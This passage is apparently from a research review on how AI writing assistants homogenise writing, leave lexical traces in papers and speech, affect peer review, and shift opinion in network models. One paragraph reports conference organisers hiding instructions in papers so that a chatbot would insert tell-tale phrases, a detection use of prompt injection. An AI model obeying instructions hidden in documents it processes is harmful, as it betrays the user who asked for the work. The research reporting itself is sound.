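Choosing one of two whole paragraphs doesn't show that a writer approves of everything in it. Writers wanted to be clear and disliked seeming extreme, but the AI paragraph usually made them seem both clearer and more extreme. When reranking made them seem less extreme but also less clear, fewer of them chose the AI paragraph. This is consistent with writers accepting that they would look extreme in exchange for better prose. They may also have cared less than they would outside a study, since no colleague or voter would read the paragraph and hold them to it.

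Satisfaction is a poor guide to faithfulness in the American trial as well. Heavy users there were about as satisfied with their essays as people who had written without AI, but they rated them as less creative and much less in their own voice. (Self-selection affects this comparison too.)

Writers are also badly placed to judge how they come across, because they may read a confident sentence with their own doubts in mind, while a stranger has only the sentence. If the assistant conveyed people's views better, strangers should form a more accurate picture of them. Röttger and colleagues tested this by comparing readers' ratings of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions, such as how confident they were. AI assistance made the readers less accurate. People don't always describe themselves correctly, and some may be more dogmatic than they admit, but the study compared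 ratings of both versions with the same self-descriptions, and ratings based on the writers' own paragraphs came closer.

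## Experiments on whether assisted writing becomes more alike

An assistant can improve each person's text and still make the texts more alike, because it tends to offer many people the same improvement. This loss of variety in wording, ideas or positions is called homogenisation. It can happen even if the assistant has no slant on any disputed question, and detecting it requires comparing texts. The main experiments on homogenisation used ordinary assistants, so any convergence they found was unintended.

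### Measuring similarity across many texts

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write short essays on questions such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" Suppose three people answer this question with two points each. If an assistant suggests critical thinking to all three, and each drops their weaker point to make room for it, all three essays will share a point.

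| Writer | Points without the assistant | Points with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | reading, patience | reading, critical thinking |
| Ben | cooking, patience | cooking, critical thinking |
| Chloe | friendship, budgeting | friendship, critical thinking |

If readers rate patience and budgeting 4 out of 10, critical thinking 7 and everything else 6, each essay's average rises from 5 to 6.5, so all three writers have good reason to be pleased.

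The similarity of two essays here is the fraction of their points that they have in common. Without the assistant, Ana and Ben have one point out of two in common (0.5) and the other two pairs have none, so the average is 0.17. With the assistant, every pair scores 0.5, so the average rises to 0.5. The number of distinct points, out of six, falls from five to four.

Padmakumar and He score each essay d on a topic t in the same way, by averaging its similarity to all the other essays on that topic:

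hom(d | t) = 1/(n − 1) × Σ sim(d, d′)

Here n is the number of essays on the topic, and the sum runs over every essay d′ other than d. Ana's score rises from 0.25 to 0.5. For real essays, "sim" measures either how much the wording of two essays overlaps or how close their embeddings are. Some researchers compare each text with the average embedding of the others instead of comparing each pair.

Variety of wording is easier to calculate. It is the number of different words in the whole set divided by the total number of words. For example, "Schools teach patience" and "Schools teach cooking" together contain four different words out of six. The same ratio can be calculated for phrases of several words to detect stock expressions.

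A rise in similarity doesn't show that opinions have converged. Supporters and opponents of a policy could all start writing in the same style and remain evenly split. Embeddings are a poor stand-in for meaning, so researchers can't reliably use them to distinguish a shift in style from a shift in opinion.

### The early experiments

Concern about convergence began with phone keyboards. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) had 109 people write captions for 12 photographs each. For some captions the keyboard always offered three likely next words, for others it offered none, and for the rest it offered them only when the software's confidence in them was high. The researchers called a word unpredictable if the software would not have offered it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to all 1,308 captions, including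 those written without suggestions.

In an experiment by Arnold and colleagues, people used about 6.7 unpredictable words per caption without suggestions and 5.6 when suggestions were always visible. Someone who might have written "hitter" would see "man" suggested and accept it. Arnold and colleagues suspect that suggestions also led people to skip words. For example, someone about to describe a green tennis court might see "tennis", tap it and leave out the colour. The experiment measured how predictable the captions were, not how similar writers were to each other, but people who all move towards the same software's predictions should write more alike.

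Padmakumar and He had 38 experienced writers and copyeditors write 300 essays on ten topics, then measured how similar the essays were. In each session, a participant wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from GPT-3 and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had further trained on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays written with it. The average similarity of the essays' main points was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 (not a significant difference) and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The extra similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text, and the sentences people wrote themselves didn't become more alike.

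The increase from 0.154 to 0.166 is small, and the experiment compared only two models. Still, it is useful evidence that preference training plays a part, because the model with that training made the essays more alike, while the one without it had no detectable effect.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories for teenagers and young adults. One group worked unaided, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had used AI.

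Access to five ideas raised ratings of the stories' novelty by 8.1% and usefulness by 9.0%. Usefulness here meant roughly whether the story could become a publishable book. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible. Readers rated these writers' stories as up to 26.6% better written, which put them level with the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

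The assisted stories were also more alike. The increase was less than one point on a 100-point scale, but the unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Offering five ideas instead of one made little difference. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by asking for an idea but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

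One possible explanation for the similarity of assisted writing is that an assistant makes each person think more narrowly. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, tested this with tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun to play with. They recruited 36 people and analysed results from 33. Each person produced ideas with ChatGPT and with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". Across the group, ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, with an average distance of 0.24 from the group's average, compared with 0.28 for the cards. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool.

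Nobody's own list of ideas had visibly narrowed, so no one would have had reason to worry, but ChatGPT was giving different people similar ideas. The cards gave people less to copy, and they had to work out what "upside down" could mean for a toy. The result is fragile. The group difference only just reached significance (p = 0.038), and Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference when they counted ideas that no other participant had.

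### Indian and American writers

Convergence raises a further problem if everyone moves towards one group's way of writing. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the US who had lived in their respective countries all their lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each on a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave.

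Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, got inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The researchers considered telling the model to give American suggestions but decided not to, because it already did so by default in a trial. When an Indian participant began writing about food, the first dish the model suggested was always pizza or sushi. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas.

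The average similarity between an Indian text and an American one on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them (d = 0.44). Texts by people from the same country also became more alike, but by less (d = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the US). The significance tests overstate the certainty of the result because they treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although only 118 people wrote the texts.

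Similarity between two groups does not show which one moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared assisted writers from one country with unaided writers from the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12). This is consistent with both groups moving towards the model's own style, which was already closer to the American one.

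A simple classifier correctly identified which of the two countries a text came from in 90.6% of cases without suggestions and 83.5% with them. Mentions of food and festivals make the country easier to identify, but on the leave emails, which mention neither, accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%, not far above guessing. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the convergence, because suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

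The assisted texts lost some cultural detail. An unaided writer describing Diwali mentioned the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and cows. A writer with AI suggestions also mentioned lamps, but added "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and "happiness and warmth", phrases that would suit almost any holiday. Unaided writers on biryani named regional styles and side dishes, while assisted ones praised its "rich flavors". The assisted descriptions aren't false, and a reader who had never heard of Diwali might find the second version easier to follow, but they would learn less from it.

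Evidence that suggestions changed people's choices is weaker. Sushi appeared in three assisted texts by Indian writers and in no unaided ones. When choosing a festival, 3 of 24 unaided Indian writers and 5 of 36 assisted ones chose Christmas, which is nearly the same share.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Americans gained more efficiency from the assistant, but this advantage appears only per accepted suggestion. Indian writers finished 35% faster with suggestions and Americans 30% faster, and the time saved didn't differ significantly. Suggestions made up about half of the Indian texts and 42% of the American ones, and Indian writers more often had to change what they had accepted, which is a plausible sign that the suggestions fit them less well. But the per-suggestion figure divides a person's whole writing speed, including words they typed themselves, by the number of suggestions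 they accepted, so a fast typist who accepted one useless suggestion would score very well.

### Whether different assistants would help

Using different models may not prevent convergence, because different models often give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a metaphor about time, many models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model produced the same motto for a self-help page.

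These similarities are hard to interpret without a comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that random pairs of answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs answer different requests, and they acknowledge that this isn't a matched baseline. Any two metaphors about time will have fairly close embeddings because both are about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They also found that the metaphors don't really form two clusters. With a stricter baseline, much of the apparent sameness disappeared, but some remained.

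The dispute lacks a set of human answers to the same requests. A 2026 experiment provides one, at least for short metaphors.

### Who supplies the idea

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) describes a preregistered experiment that recruited 318 native and 326 non-native speakers of English. Participants completed sentences of the form "It feels like … This is because …" about experiences such as a boring class or a messy room. Some worked alone, some saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, and some wrote their own metaphor first and then got suggestions only for the explanation. The table gives the average similarity of each metaphor to the others in its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

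| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests metaphor and explanation | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI suggests explanation only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

When the assistant supplied ideas, everyone's metaphors became more alike. Non-native speakers' metaphors had been more varied than native speakers', but this difference was no longer detectable, although the test of whether non-native speakers lost more variety wasn't significant.

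Dong and Yakura conclude that assistance preserves variety as long as people come up with the ideas. The last row of the table supports this less than it seems to, because those participants wrote their metaphors before the assistant offered anything, so it had almost no opportunity to make the metaphors more alike. When the researchers included the explanations, which the assistant did work on, the texts in this group were significantly more alike than those of people working alone. An assistant that only helps with wording can therefore make the wording more alike without changing the ideas.

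The experiment also includes the missing baseline. Dong and Yakura gave three models each participant's background, including age, education and first language, and had them do the same tasks in that person's place. All the resulting sets were less varied than any of the human sets, including those by people who had used the assistant's ideas. The most varied, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had about three-quarters of the variety of people working alone. Having the models write in participants' native languages increased variety, as did making their word choice more random, but the only set to come closer to human variety contained one gibberish word in seven. This analysis wasn't preregistered, but it supports Jiang and colleagues' basic worry better than their own baseline does.

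A meta-analysis by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combines 61 results from 19 studies of people creating things with AI. On average, using AI made their work more alike. The effect was small but statistically significant, at d = 0.33 according to the conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted work is more similar to the others than about 63% of unaided works are. The effect was stronger in tasks that leave less room for different answers. Preliminary evidence suggests that it also persists after people stop using the AI. The researchers told PsyPost, in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, that they want to study this "rub-off" effect further. If it is real, convergence affects how people think as well as what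 they submit.

### When variety survives

Several experiments suggest that convergence depends on how an operator sets up the assistant. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeats Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, except that the model took on varied personas. Doshi and Hauser had requested every idea from GPT-4 in the same way. The results supported the hypothesis that uniform prompting had caused the loss of variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that AI help improved student essays but made their structure more alike in some respects, and that a different prompt to the same model made the essays more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise got more varied answers by changing the prompt.

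Few users are likely to do this for themselves. In the experiment with the cards, 31 of the 36 participants pasted the task straight into ChatGPT. Those who tried more creative prompts didn't get detectably less typical ideas, though the groups were small. Users also can't see what everyone else is writing, so they can't steer away from it. An operator's software handles everyone's requests, so it could deliberately give different users different ideas.

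Another null result comes from *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), in which people wrote stories with varying amounts of AI help. When they still helped develop ideas and outline the plot, the mix of genres didn't become significantly more alike than in unaided stories. This agrees with Dong and Yakura's conclusion, but genre is a crude measure. GPT-4o sorted the stories into nine genres, which doesn't show how similar the stories within each genre were.

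The average effect holds despite these exceptions, but they make it hard to argue that AI assistance inherently makes writing more alike. Convergence is better described as the default when many people ask similar models for ideas in similar ways.

### A loss or a shared standard

Some variety is not worth keeping. Arnold and colleagues found typing errors in 124 captions, 59% of which came from the third of captions that people wrote without suggestions. Fewer typing errors make captions more alike, but this is no loss. Reducing some of the differences between strong and weak writers is no loss either. With help, Doshi and Hauser's less creative participants wrote stories that readers enjoyed more. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, readers found non-native speakers' metaphors more fitting, though no more original, when the assistant supplied ideas. If these people went without help to keep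 the overall set varied, they would lose these improvements, and the benefit would go mostly to others.

The case for worrying about convergence is that groups need their members to contribute different things. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett reports that computer scientists and psychologists at the University of Southern California argue that continued convergence could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. Theirs is an opinion paper about the long term, but a small example illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a council asks residents about closing a library. One would have written about the warm room, another about the printer and a third about the homework club, but an assistant helps all three argue that libraries are vital to lifelong learning. The letters are better written and still oppose the closure, but the council can no longer learn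 from them what each resident would lose.

Convergence is therefore a loss when a reader needed the difference or the writer would have wanted to keep it. Spelling differences meet neither condition, and the worship of Laxmi probably meets both. The leave emails are harder to judge. A boss mainly needs dates and a reason, and a common format saves time. But people also show respect in these emails, and they do so differently in different countries. The classifier nearly failed on the assisted emails, which shows that they had lost something distinctive, but not whether it was a stock phrase or a form of courtesy.

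A shared standard can be useful, but if it is close to how Americans already write, they can adopt it with little change, while Indian writers have to give up more of their own style or spend time correcting the suggestions.

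## Traces in published writing and in speech

Experiments show how an assistant can affect a few hundred paid volunteers in a single sitting. To see what happens when millions of people use assistants for their own purposes, researchers have looked for traces in published texts and recorded speech. Nearly all the assistants that left these traces are ordinary ones, but few people record which texts had help, and with one exception nobody assigned the help at random.

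### Words that became common too quickly

The simplest method compares how often a word appears with how often it would have appeared if its earlier trend had continued. In *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) apply it to PubMed Central, an American archive of open-access papers. For "these", one of the words they studied, they fitted a straight line to the share of abstracts containing it from 2018 to 2022 (ChatGPT came out in November 2022) and extended the line. On that trend, 33% of abstracts would have contained "these" in December 2025, but 50% did.

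If AI assistance caused the whole excess, at least 17% of the abstracts had some. The true share must be higher, because assistants will also have worked on abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. Let q be the observed share of abstracts with the word, p the expected share and β the share of abstracts that had AI help. If every assisted abstract contained the word, then

q = (1 − β)p + β

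which gives β = (q − p)/(1 − p) = 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Assistants don't put "these" into every abstract, so 25% is still a minimum.

Counting abstracts that contain any of several telltale words gives a higher minimum estimate of language model use than counting one word alone. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) searched 15.1 million biomedical abstracts for words that had become unexpectedly common by 2024. The share of abstracts containing at least one of 291 rarer words was 13.6 percentage points higher than expected. For a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", it was 13.4 points higher. They concluded that at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model.

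Holzwarth and colleagues chose their word sets to get the highest reliable minimum for the share of papers that used an assistant, and they argue that this minimum is close to the true share. Their estimate for December 2025 is 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers. Part of the increase from 13.5% comes from a change of method, since the newer method already gives 31% for abstracts from 2024. A paper counts if an assistant wrote or edited any part of it, so 89% doesn't mean that assistants wrote most of the text. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods. Authors use the Discussion to say what their results mean, so an assistant that deletes a "might" can do more damage there.

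The evidence that AI caused the rise is strong. Biomedical vocabulary also changed abruptly during the COVID-19 pandemic, but the new words then were mostly about the subject matter, such as "remdesivir". Kobak and colleagues found that the excess words of 2024 were almost all stylistic. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, which no event in medicine would explain.

Words like "delves" are good markers of AI use because they have nothing to do with the topic or the author's position, which also makes them nearly useless as evidence about belief. Researchers could instead count words that do reveal a position, on vaccines for example, but they would struggle to separate the influence of assistants from that of the news.

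The method's straight-line forecast also becomes less reliable with every year after 2022. Nor can the method distinguish a word that an assistant inserted from one that an author picked up from AI text and now uses unaided. Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of South Korean papers from 2025 had AI help, against 28% of British ones. Some of that gap is probably real, because assistants are most useful to people writing in a second language. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may be better at noticing and deleting odd words.

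Before 2023, authors in countries where most people aren't native English speakers used the marker words much less often than authors in English-speaking countries. By 2025 they used them almost as often, which fits the convergence between Indian and American writers seen in experiments.

### Complaints, press releases and job advertisements

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The widespread adoption of large language model-assisted writing across society*, used a different method to study writing outside science. They measured word frequencies in two reference collections, one written by humans and one by language models, then calculated which mixture of the two best matched the word frequencies in new texts. "Assisted" here means that a model wrote the text or changed it substantially, beyond fixing spelling and grammar.

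| Type of text | Estimated AI-assisted share | Latest data |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US consumer finance regulator | 18% | August 2024 |
| Corporate press releases (Newswire) | 24% | September 2024 |
| Job advertisements by small firms | nearly 10% | October 2023 |
| United Nations press releases | 14% | September 2024 |

For job advertisements from firms of all sizes, the share was only 3 to 4%. Complaints from areas with fewer graduates had slightly more AI text (19.9%) than those from areas with more graduates (17.4%). Perhaps people who find formal letters difficult are getting help with them, though the figures don't show whether the help changed what they complained about.

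The method estimated that AI wrote about 1.5% of complaints from before ChatGPT existed, so it attributes little human text to AI overall. When Liang and colleagues tested it on their own mix of human and AI complaints, with 25% from AI, it estimated 26.5%. This tests the statistics well but the assumptions less well, because real users choose other models, write other prompts and edit the results. Holzwarth and colleagues mention two such studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024, one of which estimated 35% and the other 18%.

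In all four types of text, growth slowed sharply after late 2023. Liang and colleagues suggest that most people who wanted to use AI were already doing so, or that text from newer models had become harder to detect. They also acknowledge that their method can't reliably detect heavily edited AI text. Biomedical writing kept changing through 2025, so adoption hadn't reached its limit in that field, at least. The slowdown elsewhere may well be partly a measurement artefact.

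AI overuses many of the same words in journalism as in science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) checked 27 entries from an earlier list of words that AI overuses in scientific English and found that AI also overuses 22 of them in English news.

### The same words in conversation

An author can publish "delve" without ever having thought of the word, because a machine may have written the text. In unscripted conversation, speakers have to come up with the word themselves, so researchers can use speech to distinguish a change in people's own habits from text that a machine wrote for them.

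Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 737,083 hours of podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), whose latest version covers recordings up to April 2026. They kept only episodes with several exchanges between speakers, and used a classifier with about 90% accuracy to remove those that sounded scripted. To find out which words ChatGPT favours, they had OpenAI's models edit human texts and recorded which words became more common.

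They also needed to estimate how often people would have used each word if ChatGPT had never come out, so they built a "synthetic control". They took words that ChatGPT uses neither unusually often nor unusually rarely, and combined them in proportions that reproduced the studied word's rises and falls before November 2022. They then used the same combination to forecast that word's use in later months. This is more demanding than extending a straight line, because anything that affects podcast vocabulary in general should affect the control words too.

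In science and technology podcasts, 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than forecast (margin of error 22% to 63%). The increase was about 30% in education and business podcasts, though the result for education was not quite statistically significant. It was 9% in a general sample, and sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. So the change is clearest among people who talk about technology for an audience, and they probably read more AI text than most people.

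Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. To test whether these words were already on their way up, Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates. They found no comparable acceleration after any of those dates.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) uses podcasts for the same reason, with about 11 million words from before 2022 and another 11 million from after it. Some of the 34 words on its list still never came up, because they are formal and people seldom say them aloud, so studies of this kind need enormous amounts of speech.

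You can't tell from podcasts whether the speakers picked the words up from a chatbot, from articles that other people wrote with one, or from each other. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot and described the pictures aloud. The researchers did steer the chatbot, but only in its choice between synonyms such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures without the chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

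A few minutes with a chatbot can evidently change a person's word choice for at least a few minutes afterward. Talking with a human partner has a similar effect, of similar size. The rise of "delve" is also about as clear a case of unintended influence as there is, since it is hard to imagine anyone wanting it. Yakura and colleagues wonder whether "more consequential associations and thinking patterns" could spread in the same way. That is possible, but a person can start saying "mug" without consequence, whereas changing their mind about the death penalty might put them at odds with their friends.

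### Avoiding words that sound like AI

The use of "delve" in the podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then dropped. For writing, *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam (Mezeklieva, 2026), cites work by Geng and Trotta in which "delve" declined soon after people publicly identified it as a sign of AI. Less notorious words that ChatGPT uses often, such as "significant", kept rising. Mezeklieva takes this as a sign that writers avoid words that could make them sound like machines.

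A larger study, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), reaches a different conclusion. It covers 44 years of papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, and finds that several marker words rose sharply until 2024 and had fallen back by 2026. It attributes the fall to newer models that no longer produce those words, because only some marker words declined. But the same pattern would appear if people were avoiding the words they had heard about, so it can't show which explanation is right. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for "delve" than its predecessors, which supports the CHI explanation.

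Speech is a better test because changing a model doesn't directly remove a word from conversation. If podcast speakers were only hearing "delve" less often, their use of it should have returned to about its old level. Instead, it fell below the forecast, by 35% in the general sample and 15% in science and technology, so some speakers are probably avoiding the word. However, the margin of error is wide (7% to 57% in the general sample), and a forecast based on pre-2022 data is less reliable by 2026.

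Mezeklieva also had each participant edit a news article to make it read less like AI, then pass it to the next participant to do the same. The imagined AI kept learning earlier participants' tricks, so each person had to find new ones. Participants judged that they succeeded throughout, but the articles' vocabulary became steadily less varied. This is consistent with the CHI study's finding that papers have moved towards a wider vocabulary and denser word choice since language models arrived. If AI text has a rich vocabulary, plain and repetitive writing is one way to sound human. However, Mezeklieva's participants were following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how many people write this way unprompted.

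AI use also becomes harder to measure when writers avoid words associated with it. Anyone who searches only for the words that assistants overused in 2023 will find fewer assisted texts each year, even if people are using assistants more.

### Peer reviews as evidence of judgement

Scientists who review each other's papers usually give a score as well as comments, so their reviews record judgement as well as vocabulary. Abdulhai and colleagues, whose essay experiments found large changes in wording, also analysed reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Pangram, a commercial detector, had classed 21% of that year's reviews (15,899) as fully AI-generated, according to a post on the company's own site, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025).

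Abdulhai and colleagues compared review scores for about 9,000 papers that each had one review classed as entirely human and one classed as entirely AI. They used pairs because a comparison across different papers would be misleading if reviewers used AI more often for weak papers or for certain topics. Their abstract states that the AI reviews scored papers a full point higher, but the averages they report, 4.43 and 4.13, differ by 0.3.

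The human and AI reviews also stressed different strengths and weaknesses, which GPT-4o sorted into categories. Human reviews were 32% more likely to praise a paper's clarity and 58% more likely to criticise it. AI reviews were more than twice as likely to mention reproducibility (whether others could repeat the work) and 84% more likely to mention scalability.

Pairing reviews in this way controls for the paper but not the reviewer. People who have a chatbot write their review may be busier, less expert or easier to please than those who write their own, and might have given higher scores anyway. ICLR also did not forbid AI, contrary to what Abdulhai and colleagues state. According to ICLR's retrospective on the process, reviewers had to disclose its use.

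Comparisons of review scores can easily mislead. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found that AI-assisted ICLR reviews in 2024 and 2025 were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and that more of the AI-assisted papers were weak. This made AI-assisted reviews appear to favour AI-assisted papers, which they scored 0.63 points higher than other reviews did, compared with 0.25 points higher for human-written papers.

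*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) avoids self-selection among reviewers by having models review 300 ICLR papers on their own, using one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Criticism that a paper compared its method with too few others was more common in the models' reviews, while concerns about computing costs were more common in people's. So model reviews emphasize different things from human reviews even without self-selection. It is less certain what those things are, because the other study linked scalability, a concern closely related to computing costs, to models rather than people.

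All the comparisons based on real reviews also depend on detectors. Emi tested Pangram on reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none of them as fully AI-generated, which suggests that it rarely makes this mistake with reviews people wrote entirely by themselves. But Saha and colleagues studied 50,156 reviews and found that detectors often class reviews as AI-written when people wrote them and then had AI polish them. A reviewer may therefore have reached every judgement alone and still end up in the AI group. ICLR used detectors only to pick out cases for people to check.

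At another conference, estimates of AI use varied widely with the method of detection. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some reviewers from using AI and hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot insert certain phrases into its output. This caught about 1.5% of the reviews written under the ban. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI. When researchers ran Pangram on a sample, it classed only about half of the reviews of papers under the ban as human-written. The hidden phrases catch only people who upload the paper and paste in the reply, so 1.5% is certainly too low, but nobody knows which of the other two figures is closer to the truth.

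The one study with random assignment also comes from ICML. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers took reviewers who were happy with either policy and randomly assigned 1,008 to the ban and 912 to a permissive policy, which let them use AI to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the average scores differed by only 0.002 points on a six-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.07 either way. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer.

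The trial is less decisive because so many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram classed 48% of the banned group's reviews as human-written, compared with 35% of the permissive group's, so the policy seems to have changed AI use in only about one review in eight. If AI raised each of those reviews' scores by 0.3 points, the group average would rise by only 0.04, too little for this comparison to detect. A second comparison, between whole papers assigned to one policy or the other, was more precise and also found almost no difference in scores. That makes a 0.3-point effect less likely, although 0.3 points is a bigger change on ICML's scale than on ICLR's longer one.

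The two conferences also tested different behaviour. ICML tested whether allowing reviewers to use AI for reading and polishing changes scores, and any effect is probably small. At ICLR, a chatbot had apparently written the reviews from start to finish. A fair test of such reviews would need reviewers who agree to be randomly assigned either to write the review themselves or to have a chatbot write it, and conferences have good reasons not to allow that.

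## Models of how small edits move opinion across a network

Traces in published text show that many people use assistants, but nobody has measured on a real platform whether opinion moves when those people read and answer each other's assisted posts. Researchers have instead used mathematical models to calculate how far a given directional bias would spread if people influenced each other in a given way. In the most relevant study, Tsirtsis and colleagues took the bias they had found in ordinary language models' edits and put it into a standard model of social influence.

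### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published the standard model in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour) and revises it in rounds. The new opinion is a weighted average of the opinion they started with and the current opinions of the people who influence them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = sᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and sᵢ is their stubbornness, the weight they give to their starting opinion. Each wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to neighbour j, and these shares add up to 1. Someone who starts at 0.4 with a stubbornness of 0.3, and whose neighbours average 0.6, moves to 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54.

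In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people's starting opinions keep their weight in every round of discussion, so disagreement can last. In an older model by Morris DeGroot, nobody holds on to their starting opinion this way, and under weak conditions everyone ends up with the same opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments have supported the Friedkin-Johnsen model in small and medium-size groups, while many other models of opinion lack such support. Those experiments don't establish whether the model holds on a platform with millions of users.

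### Adding an assistant

Tsirtsis and colleagues change one thing. People no longer perceive their neighbours' opinions directly, because an assistant has edited the posts. In the simplest version, it turns an opinion x into

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

where v is the assistant's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves alone, and m (between 0 and 1) is the share of the writer's position that survives. With m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, a post at 0.2 comes out at 0.30 and a post at 0.5 at 0.54. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the assistant to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and never changes their mind.

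Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.5. If the assistant edited everyone's starting opinion once, the average would rise by (1 − m)(v − 0.5) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the assistant's one-off bias. After one round of reading, the average opinion has risen by only 0.028, because people give 30% of the weight to their starting opinions. In the second round, people write from their new opinions and the assistant edits those too, which adds 0.016. The third round adds 0.009. Each addition is m × (1 − s) = 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 times the one before.

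The additions sum to the one-off bias multiplied by an amplification factor:

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

With s = 0.3, this is 0.7/0.44, or about 1.59, so the lasting shift is about 0.064. The average settles at 0.564, roughly a third of the way from its starting value to the assistant's neutral point.

This formula holds if everyone is equally stubborn, uses the same assistant, and has the same total influence on others. The last condition is met when friends influence each other equally, but not in a network with celebrities. Tsirtsis and colleagues also prove a more general result without the conditions on stubbornness and influence, in which the shift depends on who listens to whom. In this case, even a person whose neighbours would have averaged exactly 0.7 anyway can move, because the assistant has changed what the neighbours read.

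Amplification requires a factor above 1, which happens only when m(1 − s) is greater than s. For m = 0.8, stubbornness must be below about 0.44. The table varies only stubbornness and keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Stubbornness | Amplification factor | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.21 | 0.129 |
| 0.3 | 1.59 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.033 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

The same assistant can move average opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale or by less than half a point, depending on a property of people that nobody has measured for this purpose.

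### Simulations on real networks

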